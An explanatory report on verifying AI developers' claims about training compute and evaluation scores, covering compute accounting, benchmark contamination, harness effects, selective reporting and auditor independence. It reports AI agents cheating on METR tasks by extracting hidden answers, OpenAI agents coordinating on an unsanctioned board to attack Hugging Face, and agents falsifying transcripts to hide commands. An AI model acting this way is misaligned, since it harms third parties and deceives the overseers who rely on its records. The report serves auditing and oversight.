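Scher and Thiergart describe a method called compute accounting, which replaces a search for hidden training with subtraction. A data centre keeps a register of what its chips did, and someone checks it. Each chip has only 8,760 hours in a year, so the operator can subtract the recorded hours from the total to show that too few remain for a forbidden run.

The example cluster of 10,000 H100s has 87.6 million chip-hours a year. At 40% utilisation, it could do about 1.25 × 10^26 FLOP in that time. Its register might look like this:

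| Use | Chip-hours (millions) | FLOP those hours could produce at 40% utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| Main training run | 12.7 | 1.8 × 10^25 |
| Later training and experiments | 16.1 | 2.3 × 10^25 |
| Answering customers' requests | 45.0 | 6.4 × 10^25 |
| Idle or under repair | 5.0 | 7.1 × 10^24 |
| No record | 8.8 | 1.25 × 10^25 |
| Total | 87.6 | 1.25 × 10^26 |

The records cover 90% of the hours, which sounds thorough. But the other 10% could hold a run of 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP, so the attester cannot say that no unrecorded run exceeded 10^25. The largest run that could fit in the gap is:

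unrecorded share × chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

For this cluster, the records must cover at least 92% of the hours to keep the compute available for a hidden training run below 10^25 operations. This threshold is based on a hidden run achieving only 40% utilisation with 16-bit numbers. A developer that achieved 60% with 8-bit numbers could do three times as much computation in the same hours, which raises the requirement to more than 97%. The attester should use the faster assumption for the unrecorded hours, because it doesn't know how they were used.

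Larger fleets need much better records. With 100,000 chips, the unrecorded share must stay below 0.8% on the slower assumption and 0.3% on the faster one, and few companies are likely to keep logs that good. The method works much better for the American threshold of 10^26, which the 10,000-chip cluster could reach only if a single run took up 80% of its year at 40% utilisation.

The attester also has to test the lines that do have records, including the hours listed as idle. An operator could hide most of a training run at the European threshold in 5 million such hours. The power bill helps because idle chips draw much less electricity than busy ones, but it doesn't show whether busy chips were training a model or serving customers. Scher and Thiergart think it would be difficult to tell activities apart by their power consumption if the operator were a government trying to disguise them.

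The hours spent answering customers are the largest line and perhaps the easiest place to hide training. An attester could compare these hours with the tokens the company billed. Scher and Thiergart also suggest that an operator could put its chips in groups of, say, 128, with only a slow connection between groups. Chips that train a model together must exchange far more data than chips that answer questions in text, so the groups could still serve customers but could not efficiently train a large model together.

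A developer could also hide one run inside the reported time of another. Suppose the main run took 53 days, but the developer reports that it took 106 days at only 20% utilisation. The model and its token count are genuine, the FLOP total is correct, and the register balances, but the extra 53 days are enough for a second run of the same size. To detect this, the attester can check the dates on the saved copies of the model and how many tokens the run processed between them.

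Yearly accounts can also miss a run that crosses from one year into the next. If the records cover 95% of each year, the missing hours in either year alone are too few for a run above 10^25 FLOP at 40% utilisation. But those hours could be the last 18 days of December and the first 18 of January, which together are long enough for a run of about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. The attester can avoid this by using overlapping periods, for instance by checking the previous twelve months every quarter. Epoch AI argues that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense, so twelve months should cover almost any ordinary run, although a developer trying to hide a run might accept a slower one.

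### Chips that are not on the list

All these calculations start with the number of chips. If the developer has chips that the attester does not know about, the register will still balance, because it only has to account for the chips it lists.

Suppose the developer accounts for 99% of the hours on its 10,000 chips, while a subsidiary rents 5,000 more from a cloud company for 60 days. At the same speed and utilisation, the rented chips could do about 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP. A complete run above the threshold would leave no gap in the register. The developer could also split a run between listed and unlisted chips, or among several small data centres. Scher and Thiergart warn that groups of around 5,000 chips could carry out a large run together, so inspectors may also have to watch fairly small sites.

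An honest attester would therefore claim only something like "No run above 10^25 FLOP took place on these 10,000 chips in 2026." Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* that even the tamper-proof chips they propose could support such a claim only for a particular set of devices.

The attester can reduce the risk of missing unlisted chips by checking payments. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, renting 5,000 chips for 60 days would cost about $14 million. That payment should appear in the group's bank records, unless an affiliate or an investor supplied the chips for free.

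Governments could help by requiring cloud companies to identify their large customers or by keeping a list of big clusters, and Erben and colleagues discuss both options. A 2023 US executive order, no longer in force, required companies to report clusters with a theoretical peak above 10^20 operations a second, or about 100,000 H100s. The example cluster has a tenth of that capacity, so its owner would not have had to report it, yet it could complete a run of 10^25 FLOP in about a month.

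### Estimates from outside

Researchers outside the developer also estimate training compute. Epoch AI keeps a database of models, which Erben and colleagues used to compare the two calculations. An attester can look up the model in the database to see whether the developer's claim is plausible.

How much an outside estimate adds depends on its source. Multiplying the developer's published parameter and token counts by 6 just repeats the developer's own claim. An estimate based on a news report of the cluster's size is more independent, but it still requires a guess at utilisation and duration. Even well-documented estimates can differ by a factor of two, so an outside figure of 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP is not a good reason to reject a declared 8 × 10^24, though a figure of 5 × 10^25 would be a good reason to ask for more records.

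When a developer publishes nothing, researchers can estimate training compute from test results, because models trained with more compute have generally performed better. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators use this method to find models that do surprisingly well for their reported compute. The method works poorly for individual tests. In one experiment they cite, researchers used good synthetic data to raise a small model's score on a mathematics test from 45% to 68% with about 2% more compute. Epoch AI also says that the link between initial training compute and capability has been weakening as developers rely more on other methods. A surprisingly good score may therefore mean either that the developer understated its compute or that it trained the model efficiently.

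These methods also work only for models that outsiders know about. If a developer completes a large training run and keeps the model for its own use, outsiders will have no published parameter count or test score from which to estimate the compute.

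## Attesting an evaluation result

Evaluation results are easier to check than compute totals because an attester can usually repeat a test but cannot repeat a 53-day training run. A repeated test often gives a different score, though, and the attester then has to work out why.

Suppose a developer reports that its model solved 55% of the 200 tasks in a coding test. The figure depends on six facts, and the developer's records can only partly support each of them.

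| Fact | Record that supports it | What only a fresh run can settle |
|---|---|---|
| Which model version took the test | Test log, saved model file | Whether that version really performs at this level |
| Whether the company released the same version | Release log, settings in use on the release date | Whether the version customers use performs as well |
| Whether the tasks were new to the model | Date the tasks became public, list of people who held them, search of the training data | How the model does on newly written tasks |
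| What tools and budget the model had | Configuration file, usage records | How much the score depends on them |
| How graders scored the answers | Transcripts (full records of what the model wrote and did), grading code | What the model does once someone has closed a loophole |
| Which runs the developer left out | Log of every run started, usage records | What the model scores on average |

### The tested model and the released one

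A developer may have dozens of versions of a model at once. An attester can identify a version by its hash, a short code calculated from the saved file that changes if anyone alters the file. If the tested file and the released file have the same hash, they contain the same model. The attester should calculate both hashes, because a hash copied from the developer's report is only the developer's word. (Proving that a company's servers are actually running that file is a harder problem.)

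The same file can also behave differently under different settings. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, lists many settings a company can change without altering the model itself. They include the standing instructions added to every conversation, the filters on questions and answers, the tools the model can use, and the rules that send some requests to another model. An attester therefore needs a copy of the settings as well as the hash.

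The tested version of a model can differ from the released one, as happened on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. In April 2025 Meta entered an experimental version of its Llama 4 Maverick model that it had tuned for conversation. It released a different version to the public, so the votes for its entry, though real, did not rate the released model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) points out that the site did not guarantee that a model on its leaderboard matched the one the public could use.

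After the release, an attester can rerun the 200 tasks through the public interface. When a model solves about half the tasks, scores from two runs with the same model and settings can easily differ by 5 points by chance, so the attester would need a gap of 10 points or more from the original score to have good evidence that the model or its settings had changed.

### Tasks the model had already seen

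SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from open-source software projects. The model is given a description of each problem and changes the code, and it succeeds if the changed code passes hidden tests. OpenAI assembled the set in 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026, partly because models' training data had included the answers.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the company's check, in which one of its models questioned three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns about each problem. All three could reproduce the original programmer's fix, or exact details of the description, for at least some problems, and Google's model needed only the problem's ID to do so.

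GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. The tests for one of them required a setting called "edit_only", which the description did not specify. The model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the setting from the software's release notes.

A model that recites an answer has almost certainly seen it. The absence of recitation does not show that the tasks were new, because the model may have learned from answers it cannot recite. Searching the training data gives better evidence, but the developer has to allow it. The attester can also commission new tasks of the same kind. If the score drops from 55% on the old tasks to 40% on the new ones, the model had probably seen the old tasks, unless the new ones are harder.

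Training on similar questions can raise a model's test score even if the model never saw the exact questions. Singh and colleagues trained versions of a model with different shares of Chatbot Arena data. Raising the share from 0% to 70% increased the model's win rate on a closely related test from 23.5% to 49.9%, but had limited benefit on other tasks.

Keeping the tasks secret helps, but it prevents readers from checking whether the questions are any good. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) examines the risks of relying on evaluators who hide part of their testing process. The developer can also see secret tasks if the attester sends them to a model on the developer's servers. Singh and colleagues note that companies that serve their own models to Chatbot Arena can collect every question those models receive. After one run, an attester should treat the tasks as seen unless the developer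 has agreed not to keep them.

### Tools and budget

A harness is the software around a model during a test. It presents the tasks, passes on the model's actions and controls what information the model keeps from one step to the next. The harness can affect a score more than the model's own reasoning does.

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games that a player has to work out without instructions. The nonprofit ARC Prize runs it and tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on it in September 2026, using two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter uses features OpenAI built for its own models to preserve their hidden reasoning between steps and condense long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with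 the Provider Adapter.

Both scores are correct. The Standard harness is better for comparing companies, and the Provider Adapter's 99.9% is closer to what a customer could get from Astra on these games.

ARC Prize also varied the reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much reasoning a model does before it acts. With the Provider Adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even with effort set to "none", far above its best score with the Standard harness. The headline 99.9% came from the "high" setting and was the best of six scores; the "max" setting gave 98.6%. Reporting the best score made little difference because all six were between 96.7% and 99.9%. Readers can check this because ARC Prize published all six, along with the costs.

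News reports compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but the two scores came from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the outlet itself made this comparison. With the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, which is still a large improvement.

OpenAI had already complained about the Standard harness. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) showed GPT-5.6 Sol completing all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level. OpenAI wanted a higher score, but its complaint was reasonable because its customers can switch on the two settings. An attester has to name the harness that produced the score but doesn't have to decide which harness is fairer.

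Internet access can matter as much. Many solutions to SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, are available online. A blog post by the software vendor Hyrax (2026) describes an audit by Cursor, which makes coding tools. Cursor examined transcripts from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and found that in 63% of its successes the model had looked up the fix on the web or in the project's change history. When Cursor blocked both sources, the score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

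This is a second-hand account, and Cursor has a competing model. But The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks models, dropped the test after finding that some models copied solutions from change histories. Cursor's two figures also show why an attester may need a fresh run as well as the transcripts. From the transcripts alone, an attester might conclude that the model could solve only about a third of the tasks without help, since it had looked up the answer to more than half. The rerun showed that it could solve most of them, although it may have remembered some answers from training.

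The number of attempts is also part of the budget. If a model has a 50% chance of solving each task, letting it try twice raises its expected score from 50% to 75%. Both figures are legitimate if the report gives the number of attempts.

### How graders scored the answers

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures a model's "50% time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In June 2026, METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol on its suite of software tasks and caught it cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

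The result depended on what METR did with these attempts, as METR (2026) reports:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Outside the range METR considers reliable |

All three estimates come from the same test runs. The highest is nearly seven working weeks, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. An attester could confirm any of them by checking METR's arithmetic. Discarding the cheating left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, and so with an enormous range.

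METR considers none of the three a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model was not far beyond the best existing ones, based on the long-term trend and on other test scores OpenAI had shared. That conclusion may well be right, but it rests partly on OpenAI's own figures rather than METR's measurements.

An attester who has the transcripts can apply a different scoring rule without running the test again. But the transcripts cannot show whether a model that cheated would have solved the task honestly or failed if it had been unable to cheat. METR thinks the wording of the instructions can also affect how often a model cheats. To measure these effects, the attester would have to close the loopholes, rewrite the instructions and run the tasks again.

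Faulty tests can produce wrong scores even when no model cheats. OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of 138 problems in SWE-bench Verified that one of its models often failed. The engineers found serious faults in 82 of these problems (59.4%). Some tests rejected correct solutions for not using a particular function name that was missing from the problem description. The 82 problems make up about 16% of the full set of 500, though there may be more faulty ones among the problems that weren't reviewed.

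OpenAI then recommended SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing it. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter first flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, found 200 of those tasks broken. Human engineers, five per task, found 249 broken. So even a careful audit cannot determine exactly how many tasks are faulty, and neither review covered the 445 tasks the filter had passed.

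OpenAI reports that leading models' scores on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A model that scores 80.3% has passed about 587 tasks. If 200 tasks are broken, only 531 are sound, so the model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. By the engineers' count of broken tasks, it passed at least 105. Some of these tasks have tests so weak that an incomplete fix can pass, and in others the model may have guessed or remembered what the hidden tests required. An attester could correctly confirm the 80.3% pass rate, but a reader could not take it as the share of tasks the model had properly solved.

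### Runs the developer left out

Suppose the model in the 200-task test has a true success rate of 50%, with an even chance on every task. Its score will vary from run to run, with a standard deviation of:

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 200) = 0.035, or about 3.5 percentage points

If the developer runs the test ten times and reports the best result, that result will on average be about 1.54 standard deviations above the true rate. With a true rate of 50% and a standard deviation of 3.5 percentage points, the developer can expect to report about 55% without altering any answers. A developer who wanted a low score, perhaps on a bioweapons test, could report the worst run instead and expect about 45%.

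Real models solve some tasks almost every time and others almost never, so their scores usually vary less than this between runs of the same test. But a developer can also choose among different versions of a model, which adds to the variation.

Fresh runs do little to detect this kind of selection. If the attester runs the test once and gets 50%, the 5-point gap from the reported 55% could easily be luck. Ten fresh runs would put the average within about 2 points of the true rate, giving the reader a much more accurate score. They still wouldn't prove that the developer had picked its best run, because about one run in eleven would reach 55% without any selection.

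An attester can find evidence of selective reporting in the usage records. If one run of the test uses 40 million tokens and the evaluation account used 400 million, enough for ten runs, the attester should ask about the other nine. A developer can avoid the problem by telling the attester beforehand how many runs it plans and which score it will report.

Chatbot Arena let some companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private versions from Meta in the month before it released Llama 4. They could not see the private scores, so they don't know how much Meta gained. Several of them work for Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard, so they had an incentive to criticise it.

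Singh and colleagues also entered two identical copies of one of Cohere's models without telling the site. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so chance could easily have produced the difference. A company that published only the 1069 would have gained four places without having a better model. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. Singh and colleagues recommend that the site publish every score and let nobody withdraw one.

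### Four jobs called third-party evaluation

A developer could describe any of the following jobs as a third-party evaluation of its 55%.

| Job | What the attester could conclude | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the developer's report | The method described suits the claim, and the figures agree with one another | Whether the developer did what the report describes |
| Checking the logs | The recorded runs produced this score under the stated rule | Runs outside the logs |
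| Running the test through the public interface | The released system got this score on these dates with these settings | How the developer got its own score, and what the model can do without its safeguards |
| Running the test with deep access | The model got this score with its safeguards off, and after attempts to bring out hidden abilities | Abilities that nobody managed to bring out |

Reading a report can still be worthwhile, because a reviewer may notice that the test doesn't measure what it is reported to measure, which checking the logs wouldn't reveal. *Frontier AI Auditing* counts METR's review of an Anthropic risk report among the first examples of its lowest assurance level, at which auditors take most of the company's statements at face value.

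Completing one of these jobs does not necessarily complete the ones before it. An attester with deep access to the model could run the test perfectly and never learn that the developer had discarded nine runs, while one with only the logs might find them in an afternoon. The attester needs the logs to confirm a score the developer has already published, but a fresh run is better for finding out how good the model is.

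Some engagements fall between these categories. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR used OpenAI's API and received the final version, a "railfree" version (presumably one without the usual safeguards) and the model's raw written reasoning. This was far more than an ordinary customer gets, but METR could not look inside the model or retrain it.

*Frontier AI Auditing* reports that, as of December 2025, most evaluators had only the same access as the public. It roughly estimates that a few weeks or months of auditing at the lowest level it proposes would cost $300,000 to $600,000, and that the next level up might cost $1 million or more. At that higher level, auditors would repeat a sample of the company's own evaluations, which, according to the proposal, should let them catch a company that reports only its favourable results.

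### Is it enough to query the model?

Testers with black-box access can send a model questions and see its answers but cannot examine its workings. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue against relying on it. They compare it with white-box access, which lets auditors examine a model's internal numbers and retrain it, and with "outside-the-box" access to code, training data, documents and the developer's own test results. Grey-box access gives auditors some view of the model's workings, such as the probability it assigned to each possible next word.

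They mainly argue that a model can receive far more possible inputs than anyone could try. A tester therefore has to guess which questions will expose a fault, and may miss a fault that appears only after an unusual phrase. A developer who knows the questions can also train the model to answer them well without fixing the underlying fault.

Retraining a model can reveal capabilities that black-box testers miss. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers almost entirely undid a model's safety training with a small number of harmful examples. Suppose a model scores zero on a test of dangerous chemistry because it refuses to answer. An attester who can only ask questions may not be able to tell whether the model has the knowledge, but one who can retrain it has a good chance of finding out.

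Google, lobbying on the draft EU AI Act in 2021, claimed that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call the claim unsubstantiated, and Google had an obvious interest in keeping auditors out. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box testing more carefully. It treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and notes that auditors can query a system repeatedly, use the same method whatever the system's internal design, and see how the system behaves in practice. The paper leaves open when auditors need more than black-box access.

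*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) suggests that black-box access might be suitable for a minor update or a model that poses little risk. It suggests grey-box access for a large jump in ability and white-box access for the most consequential releases. Casper is a co-author, so this develops his position and is not an independent reply. The paper would still class access to a version without safety training, or to the model's raw reasoning, as black-box. By that standard, METR's work on GPT-5.6 Sol was black-box testing.

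Deeper access could let evaluators leak trade secrets, and even a model's word probabilities can reveal details of its design. Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors could run their tools on the developer's servers without copying the model, or work at the developer's offices. But they acknowledge that designing an interface that is both flexible and secure is an open problem.

Whether black-box access is enough depends on the claim. It is enough to attest that "the released model scored 62.7% with this harness", because that claim is only about inputs and outputs. Attesting that "the model cannot help with a cyberattack" takes more, because failing to find an ability is weak evidence that it is absent. White-box access strengthens that evidence but doesn't make it conclusive, since methods for interpreting a model's internals are still immature. For a score the developer has already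 reported, outside-the-box access is probably the most useful, because an attester can't discover a discarded run by examining the model's internals.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, so a score may not predict their behaviour in ordinary use.

How much any of these methods can find depends on how much time evaluators have. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a set of commitments that developers can sign, suggests at least 20 business days for most outside evaluations. Charnock and colleagues report that two outside evaluators had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They add that a longer period also has a drawback, because the developer may change the model before releasing it.

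### What the attestation should contain

An attestation of an evaluation result should contain at least the following:

- The model's name, version and hash, its settings, and whether the attester compared them with the released version.
- The test's name and version, the number of tasks, any known faults, and the evidence on whether the model had seen them.
- The harness, tools, internet access, reasoning effort, number of attempts and spending limit.
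- The scoring rule, including the treatment of cheating, with the score under other reasonable rules if it would differ much.
- The number of runs the developer started, the score from each, and the reason for leaving any out.
- Which of the four jobs the attester did, on what dates and with what access, and which facts came only from the developer.
- The result with its margin of error, and the assurance level.
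- Any right the developer had to review or block the text.
- The changes to the model or its settings that would make the result out of date.

A developer's right to block an evaluator's text is easy to overlook. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol, as they did METR's earlier report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR says that it changed no conclusions as a result, and that both sides understood the review to be about confidential information. It also disclosed that OpenAI could legally have stopped it from publishing conclusions based on non-public facts, which readers could not otherwise have known, and said that the public should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

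For the 200-task test, the central statement could be short: "The developer started ten runs of this test between 3 and 7 March. The model solved 50% of the tasks on average, and its scores ranged from 45% to 55%. We examined the transcripts and usage records for all ten runs and found no other runs. We did not run the test ourselves." A reader would then know that the developer's 55% was the highest of ten scores.

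## Choosing, paying and checking the attester

A reader can rely on an attester's statement that it "found no other runs" only if the attester would have reported any it had found. An attester is less likely to report other runs when the developer chose it, pays it and can replace it the next year.

In most markets, companies choose and pay their own auditors. A company that dislikes one auditor's findings can go to another, so an auditor can win work by becoming known as lenient. A lenient auditor can also charge less, because careful checking costs money. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison of two credit rating agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by those companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the company-paid agency seemed to have more business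 at stake.

Some researchers think auditors who are closely involved with a client cannot stay impartial even if they try. If so, changing who pays them would achieve little. The best evidence that changing the payer can make a large difference comes from factories in Gujarat, India.

### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996 Gujarat has required heavily polluting plants to hire an auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollution and reports to the state regulator. The rules were strict on paper. Audit teams needed science and engineering degrees and had to be recertified every two years. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify auditors who filed inaccurate reports.

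But plants paid only about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while doing the work at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to change the system for about half of the 473 eligible plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. A random draw put 233 plants under new rules for 2009 and 2010 and left 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

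1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and leave a small profit.
3. Engineering colleges back-checked a random 20% of the auditors' plant readings. In a back-check, someone else independently measures a random sample of what an auditor has already reported. The auditors knew the odds, but the colleges came unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks of the audit.
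4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

Towards the end, the colleges also back-checked some plants under the old rules without warning the auditors. The researchers could then compare reported pollution with measured pollution in both groups.

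| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap between the auditor's reading and the back-check | 0.30 standard deviations too low | About 0.09 too low |
| Readings falsely reported as within the legal limit | 29% | About 5% |
| Auditors' readings for airborne particles that fell just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Back-check readings for airborne particles that fell just under the limit | 19% | 14% |

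Pollution varied so widely across these plants that a gap of 0.30 standard deviations is large. For one common measure of organic waste in water, it would be about 61 milligrams per litre, about twice the legal limit of 30.

"Just under the limit" means a reading between 75% and 100% of the limit, which lets a plant pass without the reading looking suspiciously low. Under the old rules, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but the back-checks found that 59% did.

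The same audit firms told the truth more often when their contracts followed the new rules, so the possibility that the more honest firms were keener to join the scheme does not explain the results. In the second year, 15 of the 34 firms worked under both sets of rules at once. When Duflo and colleagues compared each firm with itself, its readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants under the new rules.

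The plants then cut their pollution. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that emissions at plants under the new rules were 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others, mainly because of cleaner waste water. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this difference, and capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for large violations. It had cut off water or electricity at about a tenth of the plants in the year before the experiment, so the plants had good reason to fear an accurate report.

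Every plant under the new rules got the whole package, so the experiment cannot show which part made the difference. Reported pollution rose by 0.26 standard deviations, relative to the other plants, just when the accuracy bonus began. That suggests the bonus mattered, but the evidence is weaker because the bonus began for all the auditors at once, not for a random selection of them. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another, because back-checks do little if an auditor still needs the plant to rehire it, and random assignment does little if the fee is too low to pay for the measurements. This is plausible, but they did not test it, so a regulator who copies only one part cannot count on the same result.

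### When a false statement stops paying

The role of back-checks can be written as a condition. A false statement stops paying for an attester when:

chance of a back-check × chance that the back-check exposes the lie × penalty > gain

Suppose a false statement would bring the attester $1 million in future fees, and the penalty is $20 million. To deter lying, the chance that a statement is back-checked, multiplied by the chance that a back-check exposes a lie, must exceed 5%. If 20% of statements are back-checked, as in Gujarat, the back-checks must expose more than a quarter of the lies they examine. If they expose half, back-checking just over 10% of statements is enough. With a penalty of only $2 million, even a back-checker who never missed a lie would have to check more than half of all statements.

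The chance of exposing a false test score depends heavily on the number of runs. Suppose the attester falsely reports that a model with a true success rate of 50% scored 55% in one run of the 200-task coding test. A back-checker who also runs the test once could reasonably object only to a gap of about 10 points or more, which would appear only 8% of the time. At a 20% back-check rate, the expected penalty is about $320,000, which is less than the attester gains by lying.

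Now suppose the rules require both the attester and the back-checker to report an average of ten runs. A gap of just over 3 points is then suspicious, and the back-checker would expose the same lie about 95% of the time, which raises the expected penalty to $3.8 million. But about one honest attester in forty would report an average that much higher than the back-checker's by chance, so a suspicious gap should lead to an investigation before anyone imposes a $20 million penalty.

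Compute totals are harder to back-check because nobody can measure a finished training run again. A second attester could ask the cloud company and the power company for the same records and catch a first attester who had invented or misread them. But if a run took place on a cluster that neither attester knows about, the second check has no chance of exposing it, and a larger penalty would not help.

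The condition also assumes that the attester knows the statement is false. A penalty does little to deter an attester who in good faith gives a familiar client the benefit of the doubt. Back-checks can still reveal this bias, because the errors will tend to favour the client.

### Evaluators who take no fee

METR, the nonprofit that found GPT-5.6 Sol cheating on its tests, avoids the most obvious conflict of interest by refusing payment from the developers it assesses. Its largest investigation so far concerns a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) attacked the software company Hugging Face during a hacking test. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR followed its standard policy, which rules out payment for such work but allows free use of the developer's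 models, worth about $400,000 in this case.

Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They worked from two sets of records that OpenAI supplied: more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had posted on an unsanctioned message board, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. OpenAI also set the dates in scope, 26 June to 13 July, and could remove any non-public information from the published report except the general scope and terms of the work. The scope excluded earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's systems, and the company's handling of the affair.

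Some of this evidence was unreliable because the agents had worked out how to make a transcript show a different command from the one they ran. METR found small falsifications of this kind in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. Three people could not read so much material in the time available, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents that METR describes as often unreliable.

Even so, METR reported that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI is unlikely to have wanted that finding, which is some evidence that METR did not write to please OpenAI. OpenAI also invited the team back twice, the second time to give it a broader set of transcripts after METR had pointed out gaps.

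METR acknowledges that it knew its report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this affected judgement calls during drafting and redaction, although it stands by its conclusions. An evaluator that takes no fee can still face this pressure, because it needs the developer's permission to return.

### The embedded assessors

In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to bring in independent evaluators with the same access as employees. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). Ten days after Altman's promise, OpenAI published principles for outside assessors. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, under one of these principles, the company should have time to fix problems before findings are published.

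The contracts followed on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. METR will assess alignment and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Apollo will look for signs that models covertly work against their developers. Transluce will review OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training. Goodfire will also publish its findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, so its work is closer to consulting than to attestation.

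Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* details its contract with OpenAI. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers computing costs and provides equipment and desks. For six weeks from early December, Transluce staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and can read selected tests and many transcripts. OpenAI approves each participating employee and decides on every request for more access. It can ask for redactions, and Transluce may not publish results about unreleased models. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report.

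Compared with the Gujarat rules, this contract removes the auditor's fee but leaves the choice of auditor with the company. The published terms include no back-checks by anyone else. However, Transluce can say publicly what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how that affected its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a similar right for the six people Apollo is sending to OpenAI for four months. This right is very useful to a relying party because a list of refused requests shows where the conclusions are weakest.

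Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that an investigation is not truly independent if OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors examine. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI. The article adds that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, and that OpenAI describes METR's assignment as "less expansive" than METR's own proposal. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the four assessors seem allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replies that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces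 new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports both views.

The critics are right that OpenAI has not yet done what Altman promised, since Transluce itself says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Mowshowitz agrees, but he welcomes the pilot and thinks all four assessors are good choices. He also thinks the contracts may meet OpenAI's commitments under the White House accord, which were much weaker than Altman's promise.

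### The dismissals at OpenAI

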